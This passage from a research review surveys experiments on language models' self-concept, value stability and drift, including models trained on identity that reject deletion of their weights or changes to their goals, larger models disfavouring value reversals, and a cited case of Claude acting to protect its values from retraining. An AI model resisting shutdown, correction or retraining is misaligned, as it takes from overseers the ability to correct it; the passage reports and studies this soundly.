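Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, came closer to testing reflective stability by asking models to approve or reject changes to themselves. They first trained five models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Different versions of the training taught a model that it is its weights, its current running process, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues described what would count as the end of the model, but never stated that this would be bad or that the model should prevent it.

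The training nevertheless affected the models' choices. Models that identified with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject a plan to delete those weights. Models that identified with their preferences were 24 points more likely to reject a change of preferences, and those that identified with their goal were 8 points more likely to reject a new goal. These models mostly did not become more resistant to other kinds of change. Models that identified with their whole family became much more willing to accept changes to their own goals and preferences.

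The trained models often accepted the loss of one copy of themselves if another survived, as Bostrom had expected of software. Those that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown 74 percent of the time when an identical copy would take over, but only 18 percent of the time when an unrelated model would. When given control over a successor, the models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

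This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing reflective stability. However, a stable model would build only such successors, and these models were choosing between options in imagined situations. The result also suggests that developers who want a model to accept correction should consider what it learns to think of as itself, since a few facts about identity made some models more resistant.

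Larger models may also be more resistant to changes in their values. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers inferred a utility function from each model's stated preferences, including its preferences about futures in which its current preferences had been reversed. Larger models were less inclined to accept such reversals, especially when the reversals were large, but the researchers stress that this does not show models actively resisting a change. Some models have gone further and acted to protect their existing values from retraining, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Claude as an example.

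### Argument, reading and further training

Models also change their answers when nobody has asked them to revise themselves. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety, had each debate another model for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9 percent. When the other model tried to persuade them by giving information, the figures were 72.7 and 27.2 percent. After a debate, both models also changed what they chose to do in about 40 percent of cases.

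Models that read or did research on their own changed less than models that debated. On political questions, Grok-4's stated positions shifted in 27.2 percent of cases after it read long texts, the most of any model tested. When models did their own research, none shifted in more than 10.8 percent of cases. This is the closest the experiment comes to solitary reflection, but it was brief, and the questions differed from those in the debates. None of this changed the models' weights, so a new conversation without the earlier text would start from the old views.

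Models also move a smaller share of the way towards a new view when it is further from their own. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then argued for a different answer. The models moved 30 to 50 percent of the way towards answers one or two points from their own, but only 7 to 24 percent of the way towards answers four or more points away. A model that resists an argument for a drastic change might still move a long way through a series of smaller changes, as values did between the abolitionist of 1800 and his descendants. This is a guess, because each trial used only one argument.

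Wang and Koch also made up answers and presented them to the models as the models' own earlier views. The models gave these answers more weight than the same answers from other sources. This is a problem for goal preservation, because a model that tries to keep its past values could end up following values it never had.

Further training does change the weights. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed several small Llama and Qwen models through two stages of training. In the first, the models learned to imitate example answers, and their values changed quickly. One Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, and this change was essentially complete after 9 percent of the training steps. The same model became more supportive of immigration when it learned from a different set of examples.

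In the second stage, the models learned from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. This usually changed their values little, because the two answers in a pair tended to express nearly the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues used pairs whose answers expressed different values, the training could change the models' values. A value may therefore survive training only because nothing in the training opposed it. The models did not direct any of this training, so their stability or instability was not reflective.

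### Growth or drift

Some changes models make to themselves look like moral growth. In *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 played 25 characters in a simulated desert with little water. The characters could edit a description of their own values and moral boundaries. In a pilot study, they added 111 boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. One character wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another revised its identity five times in one run without completing a trade.

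Ng and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. The prompt asked the characters to compare their original descriptions with their current ones, which may have encouraged stories of self-discovery. The researchers have not yet tested whether the new boundaries predict how a character behaves.

A model's own opinion that it has improved is also weak evidence that it has. In one of Stroganov's happiness runs, Gemini-3 Pro called itself the Weaver and described taking joy in tying threads together. Its next version was the Gardener, which objected that a tapestry is dead and cannot grow. New versions explained what had been wrong with the ones they replaced, but a few versions later the model was the Weaver again, and then the Gardener again.

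Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, judged changes against answer keys instead. They asked nine models factual and moral questions, then told them that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. For each model, they divided the rate at which it corrected wrong answers under helpful pressure by the rate at which it abandoned right ones under misleading pressure. A ratio above 1 means that the model is more likely to accept a good correction than a bad one. The average was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more likely both to correct wrong answers and to abandon right ones.

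Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models could not tell helpful moral pressure from harmful pressure. But before any pressure, the models' moral answers agreed with the key only 50.3 percent of the time, about the rate expected from a coin toss. If a model's answers have no connection with the key, the model cannot tell which changes would match it, so we should expect a ratio near 1. The pressure also came without reasons, so a person who ignored it altogether might be showing good judgement, and the models had no chance to show growth through argument.

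Any test of this kind also needs an answer key, and Archimedes would probably have listed opposition to slavery as a mistake in his. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by using a question that people have since settled. They could train a model only on writing from societies that accepted slavery, let it reflect and argue, and see whether it came to reject slavery without accepting new cruelties. If it did, it would have changed in a way that people now recognise as growth. Researchers would still not know whether to trust the model's reflection on a question that divides people today.
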